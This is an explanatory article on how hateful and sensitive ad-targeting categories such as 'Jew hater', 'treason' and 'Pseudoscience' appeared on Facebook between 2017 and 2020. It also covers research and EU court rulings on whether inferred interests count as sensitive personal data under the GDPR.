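Journalists found hateful and sensitive categories on Facebook between 2017 and 2020. Users had typed some of the names into their profiles, and Facebook's software probably took most of the others from encyclopedia topics. The software also linked several of these categories to similar audiences, but investigators found no category that clustering had created.

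### ProPublica's test in September 2017

Acting on a tip, reporters at ProPublica searched Facebook's ad-buying tool for an audience called "Jew hater" and found one with 2,274 people. Facebook would not sell an ad aimed at so few people, so the tool suggested adding "Second Amendment", the part of the US constitution that protects gun ownership, which would have raised the audience to 119,000.

The reporters looked for more antisemitic audiences. When they typed "jew h", the tool suggested "How to burn Jews", which had two members, and "History of 'why jews ruin the world'", which had one. When they typed "Hitler", it suggested "Hitler did nothing wrong", which had 15. Facebook listed all of these as fields of study.

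The total was still too small. The reporters added two groups that Facebook listed as employers, "German Schutzstaffel", the Nazi SS, with 3,194 people, and "Nazi Party", with 2,449. Facebook asked for a larger audience, so they added the 194,600 people with an interest in the National Democratic Party of Germany, a far-right party. The tool then accepted the audience.

ProPublica spent $30 on three ads promoting its own articles or posts. Facebook approved all three within 15 minutes. The ads reached 5,897 people and received 101 clicks and 13 likes, shares or comments.

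Most of those 5,897 people may not have been in the antisemitic groups. If we ignore overlaps, the audience for the first ad was 202,535 people, 96% of whom were included because of the German party. The test proves that advertisers could include the hateful groups in an ad order, but it provides little evidence of how many members of those groups saw an ad.

It is also unclear how long the categories had been available. ProPublica had downloaded more than 29,000 ad categories in 2016 and found no antisemitic ones, but it did not know whether that list was complete. A Facebook spokesman did not answer a question about when the categories first appeared.

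### Why "Jew hater" became "Antysemityzm"

When Facebook approved the first ad, its only change was to list "Jew hater" on the approval screen as "Antysemityzm", the Polish word for antisemitism. ProPublica bought the two other ads partly to check that this was the same category, and Facebook changed the name both times.

One plausible explanation is that Facebook had merged two records. Its database can store several names under one ID, as it did with "Milk", "Leche" and "Lait". If Facebook had merged a page called "Jew hater" with a Polish page about antisemitism, the search box might show one name and the approval screen the other. The patent by Lee and colleagues describes a way this could happen, in which users link an oddly named page to the nearest known concept. Automatic translation is less likely, because Facebook did not translate the other names in the order.

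If there was a merger, some of the 2,274 people might never have typed "Jew hater". They could have entered "antysemityzm" as their field of study instead, and a few of them might be historians who research antisemitism. This would help explain why the group was so much larger than those for the other three fields of study, although people are also more likely to independently type the same two-word insult than the same long sentence.

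The merger would also mean that Facebook's records already connected "Jew hater" with antisemitism. An employee could then have found the phrase by looking up every name stored with that concept, without thinking of it first. ProPublica quotes no explanation from Facebook for the name change, so the merger remains a guess.

### Facebook removes three million typed terms

Facebook deleted the antisemitic categories after ProPublica asked about them. Rob Leathern, a product manager, said the company was "building new guardrails" in its product and review processes. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, said use of the audiences was "not common or widespread".

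Slate's *Facebook’s Offensive Ad Targeting Options Go Far Beyond “Jew Haters”* (2017) reports that the magazine's staff built a similar ad about an hour after ProPublica published its story. They found 18 more hateful categories, with fewer than 1,000 people in total. These included "Ku-Klux-Klan", which 123 people had listed as their employer, and several with only one or two members. Slate added supporters of the same German party to reach an audience of 135,000 and set a budget of $20. Facebook approved the ad one minute later.

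That same day Facebook stopped offering audiences based on what people had typed into the education and employment fields of their profiles. Facebook's *Updates to Our Ad Targeting* (2017) confirmed that a small percentage of people had entered offensive responses in those fields, which then appeared as audiences in the ads interface. This is the best evidence for where the categories came from, because only Facebook could look up the entries.

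Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, later explained that the company had removed whole fields because deleting individual terms had been "not totally effective", according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook’s Sheryl Sandberg*.

A week later, Dunn (2017) announced in *Self-Reported Targeting*, a post for software developers, that Facebook had removed more than 3 million terms taken from the profile fields for school, field of study, employer and job title. After a manual review, it was restoring about 5,000 of the most common ones, such as "nurse" and "student". Facebook also promised that people would help review new targeting options before advertisers could see them.

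### Was there an algorithm?

Press reports disagreed about how the words users typed had become categories. ProPublica wrote that an algorithm had created the categories. An update to The Root's *Facebook Responds to Reports It Let Advertisers Target Nazis, ‘Jew Haters’* (2017) stated that they came from users' profiles with "no algorithm involved". According to MarTech's *Facebook yanks education, employment, field of study and job title targeting*, an algorithm had searched for patterns in users' profiles and found the same strings of letters on thousands of them.

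Much of this disagreement is about the word "algorithm". A program must have collected the entries, because no employee typed 3 million terms into the ad tool. But it could have done so just by counting identical entries.

The category "History of 'why jews ruin the world'" had one user, so MarTech is probably wrong that a phrase needed thousands of users to become a category. Clustering groups similar people, so there is no obvious reason it would produce a group of one, and it could not have generated the phrase. The simplest explanation is that one person wrote it in a profile and the software copied it.

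The origins of "German Schutzstaffel" and "Nazi Party" are less clear. Both are names of real organisations, so the pages may have come from an encyclopedia. Facebook listed the people in these categories as employees, so they probably got there by filling in a profile field, perhaps as a joke.

### Treason

Facebook removed the typed terms but kept its list of inferred interests. In July 2018 the Danish state broadcaster DR revealed that this list included "treason" and that about 65,000 users had been given that label. Experts told DR that the Russian authorities could have used the label to locate those users, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

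A Facebook spokesman replied that the company had included treason "given its historical significance" and had now removed it because treason is illegal, South China Morning Post's *Facebook to stop telling advertisers which users are interested in treason* reports. The reply suggests that someone had considered the topic and decided to keep it, though the company may have come up with this reason afterwards.

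The name "Treason" probably came from an encyclopedia, since it is a standard heading in law and history and few people would list it as a hobby on their profile. A reviewer might reasonably approve it for publishers of history books without considering what it could mean for a user in Moscow. The danger came from combining the label with a country, which advertisers chose separately.

### "White genocide conspiracy theory"

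In late 2018 a gunman killed 11 Jewish worshippers at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. Prosecutors believed his motives may have included a conspiracy theory that outside forces want to exterminate the white race. Days after the shooting The Intercept, an American news site, found that Facebook advertisers could target 168,000 people under the interest category "white genocide conspiracy theory".

Facebook defined this audience as people who had expressed an interest in the theory or liked pages related to it, according to a passage from The Intercept quoted in Memex's *How Facebook’s advertising machine enables ‘custom audiences’ that include anti-semites*. Facebook approved The Intercept's campaign even though it was named "White Supremacy — Test". The Intercept said that a member of Facebook's advertising department had approved it manually, according to BBC's *Facebook sorry for 'white supremacist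 ad'*.

Facebook apologised and deleted the category. It also told reporters that the case differed from ProPublica's because an algorithm, not users, had created this category. The name supports that account, since people who believe the theory are unlikely to call it a "conspiracy theory" in their own profiles, whereas an encyclopedia would use that term.

Facebook also admitted that its review process had passed the term in August 2018, almost a year after the company promised more human oversight, as Gizmodo reports. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Allowed Advertisers to Target ‘White Genocide’ Enthusiasts* quotes a statement from Osborne that new interests were "ultimately approved by people", so an employee had probably seen the name and approved it.

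It is hard to tell who the 168,000 people were. About 157,000 of them lived outside the United States, mainly in Africa and Asia, according to Privacy International's *Facebook allows advertisers to target "white genocide conspiracy theory"*. Some may have been following news about false claims that white farmers in South Africa were victims of a genocide. Others may have been labelled by mistake or been fake accounts. A Facebook spokesperson told Gizmodo that advertisers had mostly used the category "reasonably", citing a university lecture on conspiracy culture in America.

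### Nazi leaders and a neo-Nazi band

In early 2019, a Los Angeles musician was trying to promote a concert. When he typed "black metal", a style of heavy metal, into Facebook's ad tool, it also suggested "National Socialist black metal", an antisemitic offshoot. He told the Los Angeles Times, which ran its own test and published the results in *Facebook decided which users are interested in Nazis* (2019).

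The paper found that advertisers could target people with an interest in senior Nazis. Nearly 95,000 users had an interest in Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS. The figure for Josef Mengele, a doctor who experimented on concentration camp prisoners, was 117,150 and rose to 127,010 while the reporters were working on the story. More than a million users had an interest in Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda chief, or in Mussolini's National Fascist Party. The paper spent $25 on ads, which 4,153 people saw in 24 hours.

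Facebook had already blocked some obvious words, so a search for "Nazi", "Hitler", "white supremacy" or "Holocaust" returned nothing. But such a filter catches only the words on its list, and the names of Hitler's subordinates contain none of them.

These names are the titles of encyclopedia articles. Facebook said it had generated the audiences automatically from activity such as liking or commenting on ads and joining groups. Many people in these audiences were probably interested in history. The company said advertisers had seldom used the categories and the few ads it found led to historical content. It still agreed to remove many of the categories, and Osborne admitted that most "should have been caught and removed sooner".

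The reporters also tried Skrewdriver, a British white supremacist punk band. It had only 2,120 fans on the list, so the tool prompted them to enlarge the audience and suggested additions, starting with Thor Steinar, a clothing brand associated with neo-Nazis. After they added it, the tool recommended "NPD Group", followed by "Flüchtlinge" (German for "refugees") and "Nationalism".

"NPD Group" is the name of an American market research firm, but NPD is also the German abbreviation for the National Democratic Party. Facebook told the paper that the people in this category were actually interested in the firm, which makes it odd that the tool suggested the category next to a neo-Nazi clothing brand. Perhaps the software had assigned the firm's label to some people who had engaged with the party, much as it assigned an interest in the fruit to an account that had visited Apple's page.

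### Pseudoscience

"Pseudoscience" was by far the largest of these audiences, with more than 78 million people in April 2020. The Markup's *Want to Find a Misinformed Public?* (2020) describes how reporters paid for an ad aimed at this group in the same month that Facebook was promising to fight misinformation about COVID-19. Facebook approved the ad, and approved a similar one on Instagram within minutes.

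The reporters asked Facebook about the category on a Monday. On Wednesday evening, after several requests for more time, a spokesperson said the company had eliminated it. The Express Tribune's *Facebook gets rid of 'pseudoscience' ad-targeting category* reports that Facebook also paused some other interests while it reviewed its list, and that Reuters found "conspiracy theory" was no longer available.

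"Pseudoscience" was already in the data that ProPublica collected from users in late 2016, along with "Chemtrail conspiracy theory", "Vaccine controversies" and "New World Order (conspiracy theory)". The last name includes an explanation in brackets, the way encyclopedias distinguish between subjects with the same name. By 2020 all of these categories except "Pseudoscience" had disappeared, so someone at Facebook had apparently removed the other three and either missed "Pseudoscience" or decided to keep it.

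The pseudoscience label may also have influenced which ads people saw even when the advertiser had not asked for it. A reporter at The Markup received an ad for a hat that supposedly protected the head from mobile phone radiation. Facebook said that Lambs, the company selling the hat, wanted to reach people interested in pseudoscience. Lambs' chief executive said his company had never selected that category and that Facebook had done so independently.

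If he was right, the software had predicted, without anyone choosing the category, that people with this label were likely to respond to the ad. This would have happened through ad delivery or the kind of audience expansion that Facebook had patented. His account is the only evidence for this, and a company selling such a hat would have had good reason to deny choosing the category.

### Which cases involve clustering?

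None of these cases is direct evidence of clustering. The table shows the likely source of each name and, separately, whether the reporters saw Facebook's software connect the category with a similar audience or ad.

| Category | People | Likely source of the name | Sign of similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jew hater" (2017) | 2,274 | Typed text | The tool suggested "Second Amendment" |
| "Ku-Klux-Klan" as an employer (2017) | 123 | Typed text | None reported |
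| "Treason" (2018) | 65,000 | Encyclopedia topic | None reported |
| "White genocide conspiracy theory" (2018) | 168,000 | Encyclopedia topic | The tool suggested "South Africa" and The Daily Caller, a conservative news site |
| "Josef Mengele" (2019) | 117,150 | Encyclopedia topic | None reported |
| "Skrewdriver" (2019) | 2,120 | Encyclopedia topic or the band's own page | The tool suggested Thor Steinar |
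| "Pseudoscience" (2020) | 78 million | Encyclopedia topic | Facebook apparently matched a hat ad to it |

The signs of similarity concern categories that already existed. Software can suggest Thor Steinar to someone who has chosen Skrewdriver without dividing users into groups, because it only needs to measure how often the same people engage with both.

Some of the suggestions may not even show that much. ProPublica presumed that Facebook suggested "Second Amendment" because it had found a correlation between gun enthusiasts and antisemites, but the interest was also large enough to expand a small audience. The tool might have made the same suggestion to an advertiser who had chosen 2,000 fans of an obscure country singer. The reporters could have checked by entering a few harmless audiences of the same size, but none of the investigations describes such a comparison. The suggestions that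 followed Skrewdriver are better evidence because they included a neo-Nazi clothing brand, which has little appeal to most audiences.

Similarity could also have helped to fill the larger categories. It seems unlikely that all 78 million people in the pseudoscience category had liked a page about the subject, so Facebook may have added people who resembled those who had. Weak signals such as scrolling could have enlarged the category too, and its size alone isn't enough to tell which was responsible.

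### Conditions that let these categories through

Facebook drew category names from users' typed entries and the encyclopedia, so the list could grow without anyone proposing an addition. Social Media Today wrote in 2017 that nothing stopped people from entering offensive terms in their profiles or kept those terms from becoming targeting options. When Facebook restored only 5,000 of the typed terms, it adopted a fixed list for them, so a new insult would no longer reach advertisers automatically.

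Software that counts activity also can't easily distinguish approval from disapproval. Sabir and colleagues got a "Harry Potter" label by leaving a negative comment, and the reporter at The Markup found "Pseudoscience" in his own ad preferences, possibly because he had been investigating conspiracy groups. A historian, an anti-racism campaigner and a neo-Nazi might all read and comment on a page about Himmler. The label "interested in Himmler" is in a sense correct for all three, but it becomes misleading when an advertiser or a journalist reads it as "likes Himmler".

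This criticism applies less to entries that users typed themselves, because someone who writes "Jew hater" as a field of study has at least chosen the words, even if as a joke.

Rare categories were a problem because there were so many of them. Suppose that reviewers check 100,000 labels, that 200 of these ought to go, and that the reviewers catch each bad one with a probability of 99%. On average they miss two. The chance that they miss at least one is

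1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87, or 87%.

A reporter needs to find only one bad label that the reviewers missed. To have a 90% chance of catching all 200, the reviewers could miss no more than about one bad label in 1,900. A careful company could therefore still face an embarrassing story every year or so, although approving a name that contains the word "genocide" is harder to excuse.

Autocomplete made rare categories easy to find. An advertiser would be very unlikely to guess the exact wording of a phrase that one person had typed, but the tool completed it after a few letters. When Slate searched for "fourteen words", a white nationalist slogan, the tool suggested "14/88", a neo-Nazi code that someone had entered as an employer. The two share almost no characters, so the search must have matched them by something other than spelling.

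The minimum audience size unexpectedly made the problem worse. It probably helped protect privacy, since nobody could buy an ad aimed only at a field of study with two members. But the minimum applied to the whole order, so an order could still include tiny groups if the combined audience was large enough. Each time an order fell short, the tool prompted the reporters to add more categories and sometimes suggested which ones.

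Finally, Facebook checked ads much more than it checked their audiences. Reporters bought harmless ads, and some from the Los Angeles Times contained only the word "test". Facebook told the paper that such ads would not have concerned its ad review team, which was separate from the people responsible for the categories. That team would see nothing wrong with an ad for a history book, whether its audience was "Museums" or "Jew hater".

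The Intercept's campaign shows how this separation could make both checks fail. According to Gizmodo, Facebook told The Intercept that the ad's targeting had not technically broken its advertising policies, because it used a category Facebook had created. If ad reviewers assume that every category on the list is acceptable, they will not catch a mistake by the people who approve the list.

### Was anyone responsible?

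No employee decided to sell access to "Jew haters". MarTech wrote that "a computer did", and the phrase came from users who were breaking Facebook's rules. One could conclude that nobody was to blame, or only the users.

Facebook employees had decided what the software would do with whatever people typed in their profiles. They made profile entries available to advertisers, let the search box autocomplete them, and launched the feature without a working filter. MarTech compares this to a supermarket manager telling an employee to list every box in the cereal aisle. If a customer has left a box of rice there, the list will include rice, and the manager should have expected something like that.

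To anticipate the problem, Facebook only had to foresee that users would write hateful things in the boxes for school and employer, even if it could reasonably say that it had not foreseen these particular phrases. The company already had rules against hate speech, so it knew that some users wrote such things, and its own engineers had complained in 2013 of obscenities in profile text.

Facebook also had options that took less work than reading every term. At one minute each, reading all 3 million would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people. Reading the 5,000 terms that Facebook restored would take about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks for one person. Facebook finished its review within a week of ProPublica's story, and could have started with a short approved list years earlier.

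A minimum size for each category would also have helped, but only if Facebook had set it high enough. A limit of 2,000 people, like the one Meta's search tool now seems to apply to employers and majors, would have hidden all 18 of Slate's categories and the three smallest of ProPublica's. The categories for "Jew hater", the SS and the Nazi Party would have stayed, since each contained between 2,000 and 3,200 people. A limit of 5,000 would have hidden those too. The drawback is that advertisers could not have targeted the staff of small firms, though those audiences were already too small to buy on their own.

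The case for blaming Facebook is stronger after September 2017, because by then it knew about the problem and had promised that people would review new options. "White genocide conspiracy theory" passed that review. Blaming mainly the reviewer would be unfair, since they may have had thousands of names to read and perhaps only a few seconds for each. Managers decided how many reviewers to hire and what standard to give them, and Facebook has published little about either.

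Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg called the 2017 categories "a fail on our part" in a letter summarised in *Read Sheryl Sandberg’s Full Letter Addressing Facebook’s ‘Jew-Haters’ Ad Scandal* (Jenkins, 2017). The next year, a Facebook spokesman took full responsibility for the "white genocide" category, according to *Facebook apologises for letting advertisers target “white supremacists” on its platform* (Euronews, 2018). In both statements Facebook accepted blame as a company, but it didn't identify which decision was wrong or who made it.

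The harm in 2017 was probably small, which is the best point in Facebook's defence. The groups were tiny, and the company said the campaigns aimed at them had reached very few people. But ProPublica noted the next day that Facebook had not identified the advertisers, so outsiders could not check whether any of them were recruiting for extremist groups.

### Ethnic affinity, a category that staff designed

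Facebook created some of its most controversial categories deliberately. In November 2014, it began letting advertisers target people by "ethnic affinity", using groups it had defined itself, such as African American, Asian American and Hispanic, according to The Washington Times (2016). ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* reports that this was part of a "multicultural advertising" effort.

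Facebook staff named the affinity categories and decided their purpose, while software assigned people to them. Steve Satterfield, a privacy manager at Facebook, said the company assigned an affinity based on the pages and posts people had liked or engaged with. He stressed that this was not the same as race, which Facebook does not ask about. Yet the ad tool listed the affinities under "Demographics", and when ProPublica asked why, Facebook said it planned to move them.

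In October 2016 the reporters bought an ad aimed at people looking for a house and excluded anyone with one of these three affinities. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. John Relman, a civil rights lawyer, called the option "massively illegal", because US law forbids housing ads that discriminate by race. ProPublica later clarified that the reporters' ad did not offer a home, but they had shown that a landlord could have used the same settings.

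Satterfield defended exclusion as a normal way to test advertising. A firm might run one campaign in English that leaves out the Hispanic group and another in Spanish, then compare the results. That use is legitimate, but a landlord could use the same setting to avoid Hispanic tenants, so a category's name is not enough to judge it by.

The New York Times had a similar problem with its printed housing ads and lost a lawsuit over it in 1989. By 2016 its software rejected openly discriminatory phrases and flagged possible code words, such as "near churches", for an employee to read. Facebook could have used a similar check for any housing ad that excluded an ethnic affinity, since the advertiser's order showed that the ad was for housing and which groups it excluded.

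Human review of new names, Facebook's main remedy in 2017, would not have stopped ethnic affinity targeting, because employees had already approved the category and its name contains no offensive words. Fortune (2016) reports that Erin Egan, the company's chief privacy officer, still called it "our ethnic affinity solution" in November 2016, when Facebook announced that it would disable the tool for housing, job and credit ads. Advertisers of other products could still exclude people by affinity until December 2017, according to Facebook's *Removed Exclusion Targeting of Multicultural Affinity Segments for Ads* (2017).

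## Does an inferred interest count as sensitive data about a person?

Under EU law, an inferred interest probably counts as sensitive data if someone could use it to deduce a protected trait, such as a person's religion or sexual orientation. It can count even if the deduction is wrong. Facebook has argued that being interested in a subject is not the same as having the related trait, much as it said that ethnic affinity was not race. No EU court seems to have examined Facebook's interest categories one by one, so the answer depends on rulings about similar data.

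### How researchers counted the sensitive labels

The study by González Cabañas and colleagues began with an ad. One of the three researchers saw a Facebook ad that invited him to connect with the gay community and rent rooms from "people like you". He had never told Facebook his sexual orientation, but he found "Homosexuality" among his ad preferences. To find out how common this was, the team worked through these steps:

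1. They collected 126,192 different labels from 4,577 people who had installed their browser extension. At ten seconds per label, one person would have needed about 44 working days to read them all.
2. They made a list of 264 sensitive keywords, using Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and an online tool that finds related words.
3. Software compared each label with every keyword and gave it a score from 0 to 1 for its closest match in meaning. If Facebook had added a disambiguation tag, the software used that instead of the name. The name "I Love Italy" gives little sign of being a political party, but its tag does.
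4. The 4,452 labels that scored at least 0.6 went to a panel of twelve researchers who knew something about privacy. Five of them judged each label and sorted it into politics, religion, health, sexuality, ethnicity or "other".
5. If at least three of the five chose a sensitive subject, the label counted as sensitive. This left 2,092 labels.

Politics accounted for 58.3% of the sensitive labels, religion for 20.8%, health for 18.2%, sexuality for 1.5% and ethnicity for 1.1%. These shares are a poor guide to how many people were affected. Only about 30 labels concerned sexuality, but one of them, "LGBT community", covered 8% of Facebook users in the EU.

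Facebook attributed 81% of the sensitive labels on EU users' accounts to page likes, compared with 72% of all labels. It attributed another 16% of the sensitive labels to ad clicks. Users had added only 0.03% of the sensitive labels themselves.

The panel split three to two on 961 of the 4,452 labels (22%), so one changed vote would have reversed the result for each of them. The agreement score of 0.94 out of 1, which González Cabañas and colleagues report as almost perfect, measures whether panelists chose the same subject for labels that the majority had already found sensitive. If the team had required all five votes, the list would have contained 1,221 labels.

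### Where the figure of 73% comes from

One person can have several sensitive labels, so adding up the audiences would count many people more than once. The researchers avoided this by using Ads Manager to find how many users in each EU country had at least one of the labels. If 10 million people have "Bible", 8 million have "Pregnancy" and 3 million have both, the combined audience is 15 million.

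In the EU, 73% of Facebook users, or about 40% of the population, had at least one of the 500 most common sensitive labels in their country. The share of users ranged from 66% in France to 82% in Portugal. Adding more labels, up to the tool's limit of 1,000, made almost no difference.

The volunteers were not a random sample of Facebook users, but the team used them only to find labels and took the number of people behind the 73% estimate from Facebook's own tool. An unusual group of volunteers could still have led the team to miss some sensitive labels, which would make the estimate too low.

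A bigger weakness is that the panelists judged each label by its name, plus any tag or topic Facebook had attached. They could not see who had the label or why. "Veganism" might reflect one person's philosophical belief and another's liking for lentil recipes. The software could also miss sensitive labels, because it dropped any that did not resemble a keyword. A proxy such as "Blacknews.com", which advertisers could use to exclude Black people, might never have reached the panel.

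To answer the objection that some labels were only mildly sensitive, the researchers picked 20 that every panelist would find offensive if Facebook assigned them to the panelist or a relative. They found that 43% of EU users had at least one of these labels. But the three most common were "Pregnancy", "Bible" and "Veganism", and it is hard to believe that everyone would find those offensive.

The figures by age seem to contain a mistake, because the highest is 61%, for people aged 20 to 39, yet the figure for all ages is 73%. Perhaps the researchers divided by each age group's whole population instead of by its Facebook users. The figures by sex, 78% for women and 68% for men, are consistent with the 73% total.

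### What changed after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, took effect in May 2018. Article 9 forbids companies to process data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, or data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation. There are ten exceptions, including explicit consent. González Cabañas and colleagues reviewed all ten and concluded that none generally covered ad preferences, since someone who likes a page has not explicitly agreed to ads based on their religion.

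The same team repeated its measurements after the law took effect. *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (Cuevas, González Cabañas and colleagues, 2019) compared the share of EU users with a sensitive label in January 2018, October 2018 and February 2019. The share was 3 percentage points lower in October, but by February it was only about 1 point below its January 2018 level. The team called the law's effect negligible.

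By February 2019 Facebook had withdrawn 25 of the 2,092 labels, including "Islam", "Quran", "Christianity", "Communism" and "Socialism". Before the withdrawal, about 8% of EU users had the label "Christianity" and 6% had "Islam".

The team counted users with at least one sensitive label, so its measure would miss many improvements. The median volunteer had ten such labels, and a person who lost nine of them would still be counted. The result therefore rules out a thorough removal of these labels, but some users may have had fewer than before.

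Cuevas and colleagues also found that 67% of Facebook users across 197 countries had a sensitive label in February 2019. The share ranged from 37% in Equatorial Guinea to 82% in Malta. It tended to be higher in richer countries, but the way the team built its list of sensitive labels may partly explain this. About 69% of the volunteers lived in the EU, so the list probably missed many African and Asian parties, politicians and religious groups.

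| Label | EU users, January 2018 | Users in 197 countries, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 14.3% | 14.7% |
| Bible | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Veganism | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| LGBT community | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| Homosexuality | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| Judaism | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Suicide prevention | 0.3% | 0.1% |

### Is an interest the same as a trait?

Facebook is right that many people with these labels do not have the trait. The "Pregnancy" label covered about 40 million people in the EU. Women there were having roughly 5 million babies a year, so fewer than 4 million were pregnant at any one time. Even if Facebook had labelled all of them, at least nine in ten people with the label were not pregnant. In Afghanistan, 12% of Facebook users had the label "Homosexuality", a higher share than in any EU country a year earlier. This is not a credible estimate of how many Afghans are gay.

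Meta, Facebook's owner, takes a similar position on the law. The BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads* (2024) reports Meta's statement that it does not use "special category data", the legal term for the kinds of data in Article 9, to personalise ads. In 2018 that would have been true only if the term excluded labels such as "Homosexuality". By 2024, Meta had withdrawn many of the most obvious labels.

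Critics reply that advertisers treat people with these labels as if they had the trait. The company offering rooms in the gay community presumably wanted gay customers rather than straight people who had read an article about gay rights.

Facebook's 2018 ad rules suggest that the company understood this. They prohibited the ad text "Do you have diabetes?" but allowed "New diabetes treatment available". This prevented advertisers from telling people what Facebook had guessed about them, but still let advertisers choose an audience based on that guess.

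A wrong label can do as much harm as a correct one. Cuevas and colleagues found that Facebook had given the label "Homosexuality" to 540,000 people in Saudi Arabia, where gay sex can carry the death penalty. Someone who wanted to hurt gay people there would probably not check whether the label was correct.

Advertisers do not see the names of the people they reach, but they could trick some of them into giving their names. For example, an ad might offer a free phone and link to a page asking for a delivery address. The advertiser would then know that Facebook had assigned the person who responded the interest the ad targeted. González Cabañas and colleagues spent €35 on harmless ads aimed at religious, political and sexual interests, which reached 26,458 people, but they did not try to collect names. They cited a study of email fraud in which 9% of people entered their details on a fake website.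 At that rate, each name would cost about 1.5 cents.

That price is probably too low, since most people who see an ad never click on it. In ProPublica's 2017 test, the ads reached 5,897 people and got 101 clicks, a rate of 1.7%. At that rate, the €35 would buy about 450 clicks, and 9% of those would yield roughly 40 names, at about 86 cents each. That is still a low price for a list of people whom Facebook has linked to homosexuality.

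A label can also become wrong after Facebook assigns it. Cuevas and colleagues describe a Washington Post journalist who saw pregnancy ads while she was pregnant, when Facebook's guess was presumably correct, and continued to see them after her baby was stillborn.

### Wachter's argument about discrimination by association

Sandra Wachter, who studies law and technology at the University of Oxford, argues that the law should not draw a strict line between interests and traits. In *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* (2019), she uses "affinity profiling" to mean grouping people by their assumed interests and not just by their personal traits. Advertisers can use these groups to exclude people from an offer or charge them different prices.

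Her proposed remedy is discrimination by association, an existing legal concept that applies when someone is treated significantly worse because of a connection with a protected group, whether or not they belong to it. The EU's highest court accepted a version of this in 2015. An electricity company had put its meters about six metres above the ground, too high for residents to read, in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The court held that a shopkeeper in the district could complain of ethnic discrimination although she was not Roma.

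Suppose an employer advertises a job and excludes everyone Facebook has labelled with an interest in "Islam". The label is attached to Hassan, who is a Muslim, and Ingrid, a Christian who teaches religious studies, so neither sees the ad. If the law treats interests and traits as separate, the employer can argue that it excluded Hassan for his reading habits rather than his religion, and that Ingrid has no religious complaint at all. Under Wachter's approach, both could bring a claim. Hassan would not have to tell a court what he believes, and avoiding that kind of disclosure matters even more for people who keep their sexual orientation private.

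People may also be unaware of what they have revealed. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Public at risk of discrimination from online behavioural advertising* gives Wachter's example of a person with many LGBTQ+ friends on Facebook, who may not realise that others could use those friendships to infer that person's orientation, correctly or not.

The approach has limits, some of which Wachter points out. EU discrimination law protects different traits in different areas. For instance, its rules on sexual orientation cover jobs but not housing, though many member states have wider laws. Cases would also be hard to prove, because people who never saw an ad rarely know it existed. And software can create groups that match no protected trait, such as the numbered clusters in Zhang and Yang's patent, and existing law does not cover these groups.

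It is also unclear how much worse the treatment would have to be. Almost every targeted ad leaves someone out, and missing an ad for a hat does little harm. Wachter's standard of "significantly worse" treatment would cover many job and housing ads, but courts would have to decide the cases in between. In the United States, civil rights groups have used discrimination law to win settlements from Facebook over housing, job and credit ads.

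### How European law came to cover inferred traits

Spain's data protection agency fined Facebook €1.2 million in September 2017, under the national law that applied before the GDPR. According to González Cabañas and colleagues, the agency found that Facebook used specially protected data for advertising without consent. This included data on ideology, sex and religious beliefs that Facebook had collected from people's use of its services and other websites. The agency therefore did not limit protection to what users had stated on their profiles. France had fined Facebook €150,000 four months earlier, partly for collecting sensitive data without explicit consent.

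The first major ruling on inferred traits, in case C-184/20 at the Court of Justice of the European Union (the EU's highest court), concerned a Lithuanian disclosure law rather than advertising. The law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission then put much of this information online, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could often deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

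In August 2022 the court ruled that Article 9 covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, through comparison or deduction. Article 9 protects data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which could mean that health and orientation data must be more directly linked to the trait to be covered. The court rejected that reading, partly because the GDPR elsewhere defines health data as data that "reveal" a person's state of health. It also reasoned that leaving out indirect clues would make the protection much less effective.

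Germany's competition authority objected to how Facebook recorded users' visits to other websites and apps and linked them to their Facebook accounts. In July 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the resulting case, C-252/21, that Article 9 applies if this processing allows sensitive information to be revealed, regardless of whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

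This ruling greatly weakens Facebook's main argument. If a label lets people infer that a user is gay, Facebook cannot avoid Article 9 by showing that the user is straight or that it only meant to record an interest.

Facebook could still rely on an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the court interpreted it narrowly. Visiting a website does not make the visit public. Clicking a "Like" button on another website makes that activity public only if the user has explicitly chosen, for example in their settings, to show it to an unlimited number of people, according to the ruling in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023). This part of the ruling did not cover likes on Facebook's own pages, though the same reasoning would probably apply.

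Case C-446/21 also concerned this exception. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. IRIS Merlin's *EUCJ judgement* reports that he had also received ads related to it, although he had never put it on his Facebook profile. In October 2024 the court ruled that his public statement did not allow Facebook to process other data about his orientation, such as data from partner websites and apps, to show him personalised ads.

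The Court of Justice of the European Union also decided in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024) that Facebook cannot use all the personal data it obtains to target advertising without limits on time and type of data. This applies to ordinary data as well as sensitive data. The ruling could affect old interest labels, since someone who liked a watchmaker's page ten years ago may no longer care about watches. The court did not set a specific time limit.

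### How strong must the clue be?

The court has not explained how strongly data must point to a trait before Article 9 applies. In the Facebook case, it left the national court to decide whether the data allowed someone to learn anything sensitive. It would be hard to argue that the interest category "Homosexuality" reveals nothing sensitive. "Bible" is less clear, because Facebook could assign it to a believer, an atheist or a student of literature.

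Some lawyers think the court's approach has no obvious limit. Mondaq's *Time to rethink your sensitive data processing* argues that if the approach is taken to its logical conclusion, almost any information could reveal something sensitive. For example, a shopping list can suggest an illness, or a surname an ethnic origin. If all such data needed explicit consent, companies would have to ask for it constantly, and users might stop reading the requests.

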